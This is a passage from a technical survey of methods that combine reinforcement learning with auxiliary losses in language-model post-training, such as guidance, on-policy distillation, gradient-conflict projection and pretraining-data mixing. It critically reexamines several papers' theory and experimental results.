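*When Does External Guidance Help LLM Reasoning?* (Torres, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) treats guidance as a trade-off between bias and variance. It combines the gradient from ordinary rollouts, weighted by $1-\mu$, with the gradient from guided rollouts, weighted by $\mu$ ($\lambda$ in the paper). The central quantity is $\delta$, the largest total-variation distance between the policy's outputs with and without guidance. It runs from 0, when guidance changes nothing, to 1, when the two sets of outputs don't overlap.

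The theory makes four assumptions:

- The log-probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, at a bounded rate.
- The distance $\delta$ stays below a fixed limit throughout training.
- Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$.
- The expected squared size of the combined gradient is at most $\sigma_0^2 + \mu^2 B$, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the ordinary gradient, $B = R_{\max}^2\delta^2 T$ and $T$ is the number of tokens in a rollout.

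From these, the paper bounds the squared error of the combined gradient, measured against the ordinary GRPO gradient:

$$\text{error}(\mu) \;\le\; \underbrace{\mu^2 B}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(1-\mu)^2\sigma_0^2 + \mu^2(\sigma_0^2 + B)}_{\text{variance}}$$

It concludes that guidance helps when $\delta^2 T$ is much smaller than $\sigma_0^2$, and that the best share is $\sigma_0^2/(\sigma_0^2 + B)$.

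The formula for the best share is wrong. Setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives half that value, $\sigma_0^2/(2\sigma_0^2 + 2B)$. When $\delta = 0$, the guided and ordinary gradients are equally noisy estimates of the same quantity, so the best combination is their plain average, with $\mu = 0.5$. The paper's formula gives $\mu = 1$, which discards half the data. The paper's prediction that the share should fall during training depends on treating $T$ as the number of training steps, but in the proofs $T$ is the number of tokens.

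A deeper problem is that the theory takes the ordinary GRPO gradient as its target and counts any departure from it as error. When every unguided attempt at a problem fails, that gradient is zero, so anything the policy could learn from a hint counts as error. The paper defines a measure of how much the guidance raises the reward, but none of the theorems use it.

The condition also conflicts with the one for RGPO. If a hint raises the chance of success from $p$ to $s$, then $\delta$ must be at least $s - p$, so more effective hints are more suspect under this theory. For example, a hint that takes a problem from 0 to 0.5 has a $\delta$ of at least 0.5. With rewards of 0 or 1 and rollouts of 1,024 tokens, that makes $B$ at least 256.

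Torres and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with retrieved reasoning patterns as guidance and report that accuracy peaked at a guidance share of about 0.5, close to the 0.52 their formula predicted. But that formula doesn't follow from their own bound. The corrected formula predicts 0.26, and accuracy was lower at 0.25 than at 0.5, so the experiments don't support the theory. Torres and colleagues also list the computing time each method took to reach 50% on AIME 2024, although none of the methods scored above 36.7%.

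### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In the older, off-policy form, the teacher writes the text. SFT on a teacher's solutions is a cheap version of this, as *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) shows: it replaces the teacher's full distribution at each position with the one token the teacher sampled. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, and the teacher only computes how likely it would have been to write each token. A common training signal for token $t$ is

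$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta$$

The log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's acts as the token's advantage. If the student gave a token probability 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the signal is −2.3, and the update makes the token less likely. If the teacher's probability is 0.9, the signal is +0.59. Fresh rollouts need no importance-ratio correction, and the signal doesn't vanish when all eight rollouts fail. The student also learns what to do after its own mistakes, which SFT can't teach.

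Developers have widely adopted on-policy distillation. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the systems that combine distillation with SFT and RL. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) cites an earlier result in which on-policy distillation on a twentieth of the training set beat supervised distillation on the full set.

But the teacher must give sensible probabilities for text the student generated. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable when a long student rollout drifts away from anything the teacher would produce. They also found that the signal is unevenly spread over tokens and that differences between the teacher's and student's tokenisers distort it. Their remedy is to compare the two models' probabilities for several of the teacher's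 likely tokens at each position, not just the token the student sampled.

A stronger teacher isn't always more effective. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, was the least effective, behind a 1.7-billion-parameter counterpart. A teacher's effectiveness depended on how informative its scores were on the student's own rollouts.

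Students can also pick up a teacher's faults. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* compared on-policy distillation with SFT on filtered teacher solutions for two vision-language tasks. Distillation was competitive only with small amounts of data, and only where the teacher reliably finished its solutions. Where it did not, the student's unfinished answers clustered on the same problems as the teacher's. Distillation after SFT could even undo the student's learned tendency to finish. Filtering removes the teacher's bad solutions from the SFT data, whereas distillation uses the teacher's probabilities on whatever text the student generates.

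The teacher also has to process every rollout during training and return token probabilities, so a stored set of solutions or a service that returns only text is not enough. A developer training the strongest available model may have no suitable teacher. When distillation runs alongside RL, its gradient can still oppose the reward gradient, a conflict that the CORD method handles by projection.

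## When the two gradients pull against each other

The gradients of the RL loss and the auxiliary loss each give the direction that lowers their own loss fastest, and each update follows the sum of the two. If the directions partly oppose each other, both losses fall by less than they would alone, and one of them may rise. Several methods detect this gradient conflict and edit the combined gradient to limit the harm, though the size of that harm is less certain than their papers suggest.

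### How conflict slows each loss

Write $u = \nabla L_{\text{RL}}$ for the RL gradient and $v = \lambda \nabla L_{\text{aux}}$ for the weighted auxiliary gradient. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta(u+v)$. For a small step, each loss changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

$$\Delta L_{\text{RL}} \approx -\eta\,\big(\|u\|^2 + \langle u, v\rangle\big), \qquad \lambda\,\Delta L_{\text{aux}} \approx -\eta\,\big(\|v\|^2 + \langle u, v\rangle\big)$$

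The same cross term, $\langle u, v\rangle$, appears in the change to each weighted loss. When it is negative, the gradients conflict, and progress on each weighted loss falls by the same amount.

Changing $\lambda$ can't make conflicting gradients agree. The cross term equals $\lambda\langle \nabla L_{\text{RL}}, \nabla L_{\text{aux}}\rangle$, so a positive $\lambda$ scales it without changing its sign. The cosine of the angle between the gradients doesn't depend on $\lambda$.

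If $u = (1, 0)$ and, at $\lambda = 1$, $v = (-0.6, 0.8)$, both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.6. Trained alone, each weighted loss would fall by 1 per unit of learning rate. With the summed gradient, $(0.4, 0.8)$, each falls by 0.4.

At $\lambda = 0.1$, RL progress recovers to 0.94, but the auxiliary loss gets worse, with progress of −0.05. At $\lambda = 2$, the RL loss gets worse instead. Both losses improve only if $\lambda$ is between 0.6 and 1.67.

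In general, the top of this range is $1/\cos^2$ times the bottom. This factor is 2.8 at a cosine of −0.6 and 10,000 at a cosine of −0.01. A conflict can therefore be serious or negligible depending on the size of the cosine, which a count of negative cosines does not measure.

### How often the gradients conflict

*CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined GRPO with on-policy distillation to train agents. The teacher was the current policy with written advice about the task added to its prompt. One of the tasks was WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that matches an instruction. In a WebShop run with Qwen3-1.7B and $\lambda = 0.001$, the cosine between the two gradients was negative in 1,322 of the 2,741 logged mini-batches (48.2%).

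*Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for SFT and GRPO. Its "gradient conflict ratio" averaged 0.505 over 100 steps of joint training, with ten-step averages between 0.499 and 0.513, and the researchers conclude that the conflict persists. They don't define the ratio. It may be the share of parameters for which the two gradients have opposite signs, which is how they compare finished models. It can't be the share of steps with a negative inner product, because over ten steps that share would be a multiple of 0.1.

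Both figures are close to what two unrelated gradients would give. The cosine between random directions in $d$ dimensions is symmetric around zero, so it's negative half the time, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.00002 for 1.7 billion parameters. If the sign in each WebShop mini-batch were a coin flip, we would expect 1,370 conflicts. The observed count of 1,322 is slightly fewer, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

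Real gradients concentrate on fewer dimensions than random directions do, and in the WebShop run both losses used the same rollouts, so the cosines were probably much larger in magnitude than 0.00002. But Yu and colleagues plot cosines only for the conflicting mini-batches. If the positive cosines were equally large, the distillation loss helped RL as often as it hindered it. Pairing each RL gradient with a distillation gradient from an unrelated mini-batch would have given a baseline.

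The effect of a conflict also depends on the relative length of the gradients. In an ALFWorld experiment (household tasks in a text-based simulator), the median length of $v$ was only 0.009 to 0.013 times that of $u$. At a ratio of 0.013, a distillation gradient directly opposite the RL gradient would reduce RL's first-order progress by 1.3%. The reduction could be larger in mini-batches where the RL gradient is unusually small, for instance because the rollouts in most groups all received the same reward.

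### Comparing finished models

Yuan and colleagues also compared an SFT model and an RL model trained from the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B base by subtracting the base parameters from each. The SFT change had about 30 times the norm of the RL change, and the two changes had opposite signs for 44.91% of parameters. Yuan and colleagues call this severe interference, but unrelated changes would have opposite signs for about half the parameters, so 44.91% indicates slight agreement.

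The length gap is hard to interpret because it depends on the learning rate. For the models they trained themselves, Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL ($5\times10^{-5}$ against $10^{-6}$). The 7B models came from an earlier project.

The proposed remedy is to train the SFT and RL models separately, zero the smaller entries in each model's weight change, and add scaled versions of both changes to the base model. In a test that kept only the largest 10% of entries in each change, sign conflicts fell to 7.1% of the RL change's remaining entries. Most of this drop is automatic, because an entry that is zero in the SFT change can't have a sign conflict. If the surviving entries overlapped at random, only about 5% would conflict.

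A more informative test added both changes in full, with no pruning. The combined model averaged 47.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the SFT model and 45.5% for the RL model. If the two changes mostly cancelled each other, the combined model should not beat both of the others. Adding the RL change also raised the SFT model's score by 3.7 points, so the RL change still had an effect despite being much smaller than the SFT change.

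### Interference between tasks

Other work from 2026 compares gradients from different tasks within the same training method. It suggests whether RL or SFT is more likely to disturb the rest of the model, though it doesn't compare the two directly.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. SFT raised accuracy on the trained task by 4.0 points on average and lowered it on the other tasks by 5.1. RL raised accuracy on both, by 6.8 points on the trained task and 2.3 on the others. The gap widened when the model was trained on the four tasks in sequence. Accuracy on logic fell from 31% to 9% with SFT and rose to 43% with RL.

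The parameter changes from RL on different tasks had an average length of about 0.03, and the cosines between them were around 0.00001, roughly what unrelated directions would give in a model this size. The changes from SFT had an average length of 7.4, and their cosines ranged from about 0.1 to nearly 1 in absolute value. A few of the SFT pairs, such as mathematics and code, pointed in opposite directions.

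Large positive cosines don't count as conflict under the definition above. To first order, they imply that a step on one task should help the other, yet SFT on one task usually hurt the others. SFT probably changes the weights too much for a first-order approximation to predict the effect. So a positive inner product at each step doesn't rule out damage to other tasks over a whole run.

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through GRPO's advantages, which sum to zero within a group. Write $S_k = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$ for the gradient that would make rollout $k$ more likely, $\bar S$ for the group's average of these gradients, and $A_k$ for the advantage. Then

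$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k S_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k\,(S_k - \bar S)$$

Anything common to all the rollouts' gradients cancels, and only the differences between rollouts affect the update. SFT has no such subtraction, so every expert trace contributes its full gradient, including any part that traces from other tasks share. From this, the paper derives upper limits on the expected inner product between tasks $i$ and $j$:

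$$|I_{\text{SFT}}(i,j)| \le M_i M_j, \qquad |I_{\text{RL}}(i,j)| \le V_i V_j$$

$M$ bounds the root-mean-square length of the expert gradients, and $V$ bounds the spread of the rollout gradients around their group average. Measured lengths were about 7.1 for the expert gradients and 0.01 for the differences between rollout gradients.

These limits explain why RL's interference is small in absolute terms, but they don't establish that RL gradients are orthogonal, because two very short gradients have a small inner product even if they point in exactly opposite directions. The evidence for near-orthogonal directions comes from the measured cosines.

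*Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the data from that of the loss. On mathematics, the parameters moved a distance of 6.5 with SFT on a fixed dataset, 2.36 with SFT on the model's own correct answers, and 0.78 with RL. Much of the reduction came from using the model's own text, which fits the earlier evidence that text close to the policy disrupts it less.

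When pairs of models trained on different tasks were merged with one standard method, the SFT models lost 19% of their original performance on average and the RL models lost 7.1%. Moving either kind of model the same distance in a random direction did little harm, so the direction of the SFT changes matters as well as their size.

### Ways to edit the combined gradient

*GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest rule. If the inner product of the two gradients is positive, it uses both losses. Otherwise it drops the SFT loss for that step.

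PCGrad, a 2020 method for training one network on several tasks, keeps both losses. When their gradients conflict, it removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other, then adds the results.

CORD edits only one gradient. The developer chooses which loss to protect, and CORD leaves that gradient intact. To protect RL, it replaces a conflicting $v$ with

$$\tilde v = v - \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\|u\|^2}\, u$$

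This is the smallest change to $v$ that stops it opposing $u$. The combined gradient $u + \tilde v$ gives RL its full first-order progress of $\|u\|^2$. Protecting the auxiliary loss works the same way with $u$ and $v$ exchanged.

The following table applies each rule to $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (-0.6, 0.8)$:

| Rule | Combined gradient | RL progress | Auxiliary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
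| GTA | (1, 0) | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| CORD, protecting RL | (1, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| CORD, protecting the auxiliary loss | (0.04, 1.28) | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 1.28) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

CORD protects RL progress, raising it from 0.4 to 1, but it cuts auxiliary progress from 0.4 to 0.04. A smaller $\lambda$ would make auxiliary progress negative. A developer who adds expert guidance to speed up RL may accept this trade-off, but one who adds a loss to preserve a safety property may prefer to protect that loss instead.

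Here PCGrad's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the plain sum and is 1.6 times as long, so a higher learning rate would give the same apparent improvement on both losses. The directions always match when the gradients of the two losses have equal length.

When the gradients have unequal lengths, PCGrad changes the direction of the update and can reduce RL progress more than the conflict did. At $\lambda = 0.1$, RL progress is 0.94 with the plain sum and 0.64 with PCGrad. The component that PCGrad removes from $u$ depends on the angle between the gradients, not on the length of $v$, so a small $\lambda$ doesn't make the correction small. The same is true of CORD when it protects the auxiliary loss.

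GTA's rule is wasteful when the gradients are nearly orthogonal. If $v$ is $(-0.01, 1)$, using both losses reduces RL's progress by 1%, and the auxiliary loss still makes 99% of the progress it would make alone. GTA would still drop the auxiliary loss. If the cosine is negative about half the time, as in the measurements above, GTA discards about half of its supervised updates to prevent RL slowdowns that may be tiny.

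Zeng and colleagues tested their rule on text classification with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The model writes a guess, some reasoning and a final answer. The SFT loss covers only the guess, and the RL loss covers everything else. The two gradients can still conflict, because the same parameters produce all three parts.

On a five-class sentiment test, Qwen2.5-3B scored 61.6% with GTA, 60.7% with SFT and 58.6% with GRPO. Training the guess with RL instead of SFT lowered GTA's score to 57.4%, so supervising the guess helped. The paper has no run without the conflict rule, so the rule's contribution is unknown. HPT's switch, described earlier, prevents conflict only within a single prompt.

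### What CORD's results support

Yu and colleagues added CORD to three existing recipes that combine GRPO with distillation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 150 iterations, protected RL, and edited the distillation gradient only when the two conflicted. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Recipe | ALFWorld, plain sum | ALFWorld, CORD | WebShop, plain sum | WebShop, CORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
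| Skill-SD | 76.4 | 77.9 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
| GRPO+OPSD | 65.0 | 80.9 | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| SDAR | 73.8 | 77.7 | 60.7 | 64.6 |

GRPO without distillation scored 71.3% on ALFWorld and 59.2% on WebShop. CORD improved all three recipes on ALFWorld, by 1.5 to 15.9 points, and two of the three on WebShop. In a smaller comparison of two recipes at 7 billion parameters, CORD added 7.5 and 7.9 points on ALFWorld. On WebShop, it raised one recipe's score by 2.9 points and lowered the other's by 1.8.

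Each score comes from a single training seed. The researchers evaluated each finished model four times, which measures the randomness of its answers but not the variation between training runs. Even when that variation is ignored, only two of the six differences in the table are significant at the 5% level after correction for the paper's 27 comparisons: the 15.9-point gain and Skill-SD's gain on WebShop.

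The paper's WebShop results give an indirect estimate of the variation between runs. Two separate sets of trained models with the same stated configuration (the same model, distillation loss, $\lambda$ of 0.005 and form of CORD) scored 61.9% and 55.6%. That 6.3-point gap is larger than either of CORD's gains on WebShop.

The 15.9-point gain is also hard to attribute to conflict between RL and a teacher. The gradient of the distillation loss, as implemented in GRPO+OPSD, doesn't depend on the teacher's probabilities and raises the probability of every token the policy wrote. On fresh rollouts this gradient averages out to about zero, because the policy samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the distillation loss adds mostly noise. Yu and colleagues leave GRPO+OPSD out of their 7B comparison because its gradient can't reflect disagreement with the teacher.

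Removing harmful noise could explain a recovery to the 71.3% that GRPO reached alone, but it doesn't readily explain a score of 80.9%. Variation between runs may account for part of the gain.

A further comparison on WebShop varied the rule. "Always" means that CORD also removes the component of the edited gradient that agrees with the protected one:

| Rule | Success at $\lambda = 0.001$ (%) | Success at $\lambda = 0.005$ (%) |
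|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| CORD, protecting RL, on conflict | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| CORD, protecting RL, always | 62.7 | 61.3 |
| CORD, protecting distillation, on conflict | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| CORD, protecting distillation, always | 38.9 | 62.1 |
| PCGrad | 63.1 | 58.9 |

Nine of the ten edited runs beat the plain sum at the same $\lambda$, which is some evidence that editing helps. But the rules don't rank as the theory predicts. Removing helpful components should slow RL, yet at $\lambda = 0.001$ it raised the score from 59.4% to 62.7%. PCGrad was the best rule at one setting and the weakest of the edited runs at the other. The collapse to 38.9% would fit the earlier point that protecting the auxiliary loss can change the RL gradient substantially even when $\lambda$ is tiny. Each setting was run only once, so these differences can't support a recommendation.

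CORD also makes training slower, because it must accumulate each gradient separately over the whole mini-batch before comparing them. In the paper's timings, the parameter update took 1.78 times as long as with a summed loss. Generating rollouts takes most of the time in each iteration, so a full iteration would take an estimated 1.2 times as long.

### What the optimiser does to the edited gradient

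CORD's guarantee covers the gradient that enters the optimiser. Language-model training usually applies global norm clipping and then Adam, and both change the step.

Global norm clipping shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit, which was 1 in CORD's experiments. Clipping preserves the gradient's direction, so protected RL progress stays positive, but it can become smaller. In the worked example, CORD's combined gradient $(1, 0.8)$ has length 1.28, and clipping reduces RL progress from 1 to 0.78. An auxiliary gradient can slow RL this way even when the two gradients don't conflict. If the RL gradient is $u = (1, 0)$ and the auxiliary gradient is orthogonal to it and three times as long, clipping their sum reduces RL progress from 1 to 0.32.

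Adam can change the direction of the combined gradient because it rescales each parameter separately. It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Suppose the RL gradient is $(1, 1)$ and the auxiliary gradient, after projection, is $(2, -2)$. They are orthogonal, so to first order, a step along their sum, $(3, -1)$, reduces the RL loss as much as the RL gradient would alone. But Adam's first step moves every parameter by the same amount and keeps only the signs, so it follows $(1, -1)$. This is orthogonal to the RL gradient, so RL makes no progress. With a different history of squared gradients, the RL loss could rise.

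Adam's running averages also mix the two losses over time. With the settings in CORD's experiments, the current gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the average of gradients, and the previous one has 0.09. If GTA drops a conflicting SFT gradient under these settings, SFT gradients from earlier steps still influence the update. The average of squared gradients changes more slowly, with a half-life of about 700 steps. Large SFT gradients raise this average for the parameters they affect, which makes later RL steps on those parameters smaller. Methods that alternate RL and SFT steps have the same problem if both share one Adam state.

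Keeping a separate Adam state for each loss would stop the two gradient histories from mixing, but it requires storing two more numbers per parameter. Because Adam largely cancels any constant factor on a loss, $\lambda$ would then have to multiply the auxiliary step instead of the auxiliary loss.

### The proof that the stages can't be decoupled

Training in separate stages avoids adding the two gradients, but a later stage can still undo an earlier one. In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to prove that this is unavoidable whichever stage comes first, but their theorems depend on strong assumptions.

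For SFT followed by RL, they assume that both stages use prompts from the same distribution and that SFT reproduces the distribution of the demonstrations exactly. They also assume that RL then finds the best possible policy for a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards the SFT model. That policy has a known form:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

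where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over the demonstrations gives the increase in SFT loss:

$$C_1 = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log Z(x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{demo}}}[r(x,y)]\Big] \ge 0$$

Suppose half of the demonstrated answers to a prompt earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0. The SFT loss then rises by 0.12 when $\beta = 1$ and by 4.3 when $\beta = 0.1$, because a weaker penalty lets RL move the policy further from the demonstrations.

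The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because if SFT has already reached the lowest possible loss, no later change can lower it. The increase in SFT loss also isn't necessarily harmful, since in this example it comes from abandoning the answers that earned no reward. $C_1$ is zero whenever all the demonstrated answers to a prompt earn the same reward. This is true of a dataset containing only correct solutions under a right-or-wrong reward, so the theorem allows RL to follow SFT on such data without increasing the loss.

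For RL followed by SFT, Niu and colleagues assume that RL has reached a local maximum of the expected reward $J$ and that SFT then moves the policy by a KL divergence of at least $a > 0$, but not too far. The proof adds a condition that the paper doesn't list among its numbered assumptions: near the RL policy, the reward must fall by at least a constant $\kappa$ times the KL divergence. (The paper writes $\lambda(B)$ for $\kappa$, which has nothing to do with the mixing coefficient.) It follows that

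$$J(\pi_{\text{SFT}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{RL}}) - \kappa a$$

This condition is nearly equivalent to the conclusion, because it requires any move away from the RL policy to lower the reward. It fails whenever several answers are equally good. For example, if a short and a long solution are both correct, SFT can move probability from one to the other without changing the reward.

A weaker result in the paper assumes only a limit $B$ on the KL divergence and a limit $R_{\max}$ on the size of the reward. SFT then can't raise or lower the expected reward by more than $R_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$. The limit on how far the reward can fall is more useful in practice. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $B = 0.02$, SFT after RL can lower the expected reward by at most 0.2.

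The experiments used Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss rose abruptly and eventually exceeded the untrained model's. The theorem doesn't explain this rise, because all the demonstrations carry the correct label. A reward for correct labels is therefore the same for each demonstration, and $C_1$ should be zero. Imperfect fitting or a change in answer format during RL may have raised the loss.

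When SFT came after RL, two epochs of it left accuracy at about 67%, below the untrained model's 69%. Training on correct labels would normally raise accuracy on this task, so the SFT stage may have been faulty. Niu and colleagues conclude that developers should optimise SFT and RL jointly, but a joint loss also involves a trade-off, so the theorems are no reason to prefer it to separate stages.

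## Mixing in pretraining data to preserve existing abilities

Most of the auxiliary losses described so far teach the policy to solve problems it fails. An older type, which OpenAI used in 2022, adds a next-token loss on pretraining text to stop RL from damaging abilities the model already has. At least one large developer still used a version of this loss in 2025, but newer experiments suggest that RL on narrow, checkable tasks does little damage to existing abilities.

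### The alignment tax and PPO-ptx

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a group of models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 to follow instructions. Contractors ranked responses, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and PPO trained the policy to score well on the reward model. The contractors preferred the trained models' responses, but the models had become worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an alignment tax. They worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to keep using unaligned models.

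Their remedy, PPO-ptx, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first part is the reward minus a KL penalty, with coefficient $\beta = 0.02$, for drifting from the supervised model that RL started from. The second part raises the probability of documents $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues write $\gamma$ for $\lambda$ and set it to 27.8. The two terms have different scales, so this value doesn't mean that pretraining text matters 28 times as much as the reward.

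Training used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode, or about two million in all. With $\lambda$ held constant, extra examples make the gradient of the pretraining loss less noisy without giving that loss more weight. The noise matters because the trainer multiplies this gradient by 27.8. With only four examples per episode, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. Preliminary runs with 32 got better human ratings but took a few times longer. Eight was a compromise that still doubled the training time compared with PPO alone.

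### What the mix recovered

The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuAD and DROP contain questions about passages of text, and DROP's questions require counting, comparing or arithmetic. Few-shot prompts include solved examples, unlike zero-shot prompts. The scores are F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, except for the translation scores, which are BLEU.

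| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of PPO's loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 | all |
| SQuAD, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 | 78% |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 15% |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% |

The mix recovered most of the loss in every row except zero-shot DROP. There, the SFT model was almost as weak as the PPO model, so supervised training may have caused most of the damage. The SFT column is only a rough guide, because PPO started from a separate, shorter SFT run that included 10% pretraining data. On the smaller models, the mix recovered nothing on either zero-shot test. The 6-billion-parameter model's zero-shot SQuAD score was 58.7 before alignment, 47.4 with PPO and 47.2 with PPO-ptx.

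Part of the zero-shot loss may come from the model writing longer answers. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes a correct nine-word sentence containing those three words, its F1 is only 0.5. Solved examples in the prompt show the model that a short answer is wanted, and DROP's loss under PPO was about half as large with them. But longer answers can't explain the whole loss, since SQuAD scores fell by 18 points even with examples.

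The contractors liked PPO and PPO-ptx responses about equally, so mixing in pretraining data did little harm by that measure. But pretraining text contains popular misconceptions as well as useful knowledge, and the pretraining loss preserves both. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, 31% of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3's answers were true. PPO raised this to 55%, but with PPO-ptx it was only 30%. At 175 billion parameters the gap was much smaller, with 76% true answers for PPO and 71% for PPO-ptx.

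### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

A KL penalty also discourages change and needs no extra data, so Ouyang and colleagues tested it as an alternative on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They removed the pretraining loss, used the original GPT-3 as the reference and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With the pretraining loss, a $\lambda$ of 20 or more reversed the losses with little reduction in reward. (The finished model of this size bears that out only for few-shot prompts.)

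The penalty applies only to rollouts, which here are answers to customers' prompts. It can therefore protect translation only indirectly, by restricting changes to the parameters that both tasks share. A penalty strong enough to do that also blocks the changes that RL is supposed to make. The pretraining loss trains the model directly on text that requires the old abilities, while still letting the policy change how it answers customers.

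Mixing in pretraining data also made PPO less sensitive to its learning rate. Without the mix, every run with a learning rate above about $8\times10^{-6}$ diverged. But in runs twice as long as usual, scores on SQuAD and DROP started above GPT-3's and fell slightly below them, even with the mix.

### What later developers did

Results from other developers showed that the mix wasn't always necessary or easy to tune. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), RLHF without pretraining data badly hurt small models' existing abilities but not those of larger models. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), from Alibaba, reports that a large pretraining coefficient impeded alignment, while a small one did little to preserve existing abilities. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compared several remedies and got the best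 trade-off by averaging the model's weights from before and after RL.

The loss reappeared in 2025 in Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot trained it with RL on many kinds of task at once, including mathematics, coding, instruction following and safety. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes adding a "PTX loss" that uses hand-selected, high-quality samples instead of the random pretraining text in OpenAI's version. The loss is meant to keep the model from forgetting this material and from overfitting to the limited set of RL tasks. According to the report, it "substantially improves the model's generalization" across domains, but the passage gives no coefficient and no comparison with a run that lacked the loss.

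The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers Kimi K2's successor, doesn't mention a PTX loss in its RL section or include one in the printed objective. This is weak evidence that Moonshot dropped the loss, because Kimi K2's printed objective also omits it and only the accompanying text describes it. Reports from one developer also can't show how common the practice is.

### How much RL forgets without help

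Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured forgetting under SFT and RL. They trained four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three target tasks: IFEval (following instructions such as length limits), MMLU (general knowledge) or Countdown (arithmetic puzzles). They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks.

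SFT used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. RL used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A third method, REINFORCE, is a simpler policy gradient with no baseline. With this reward, wrong responses contribute nothing to its gradient, so it amounts to SFT on correct responses sampled from the current policy. Each cell gives the gain on the target task, then the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

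| Model and target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

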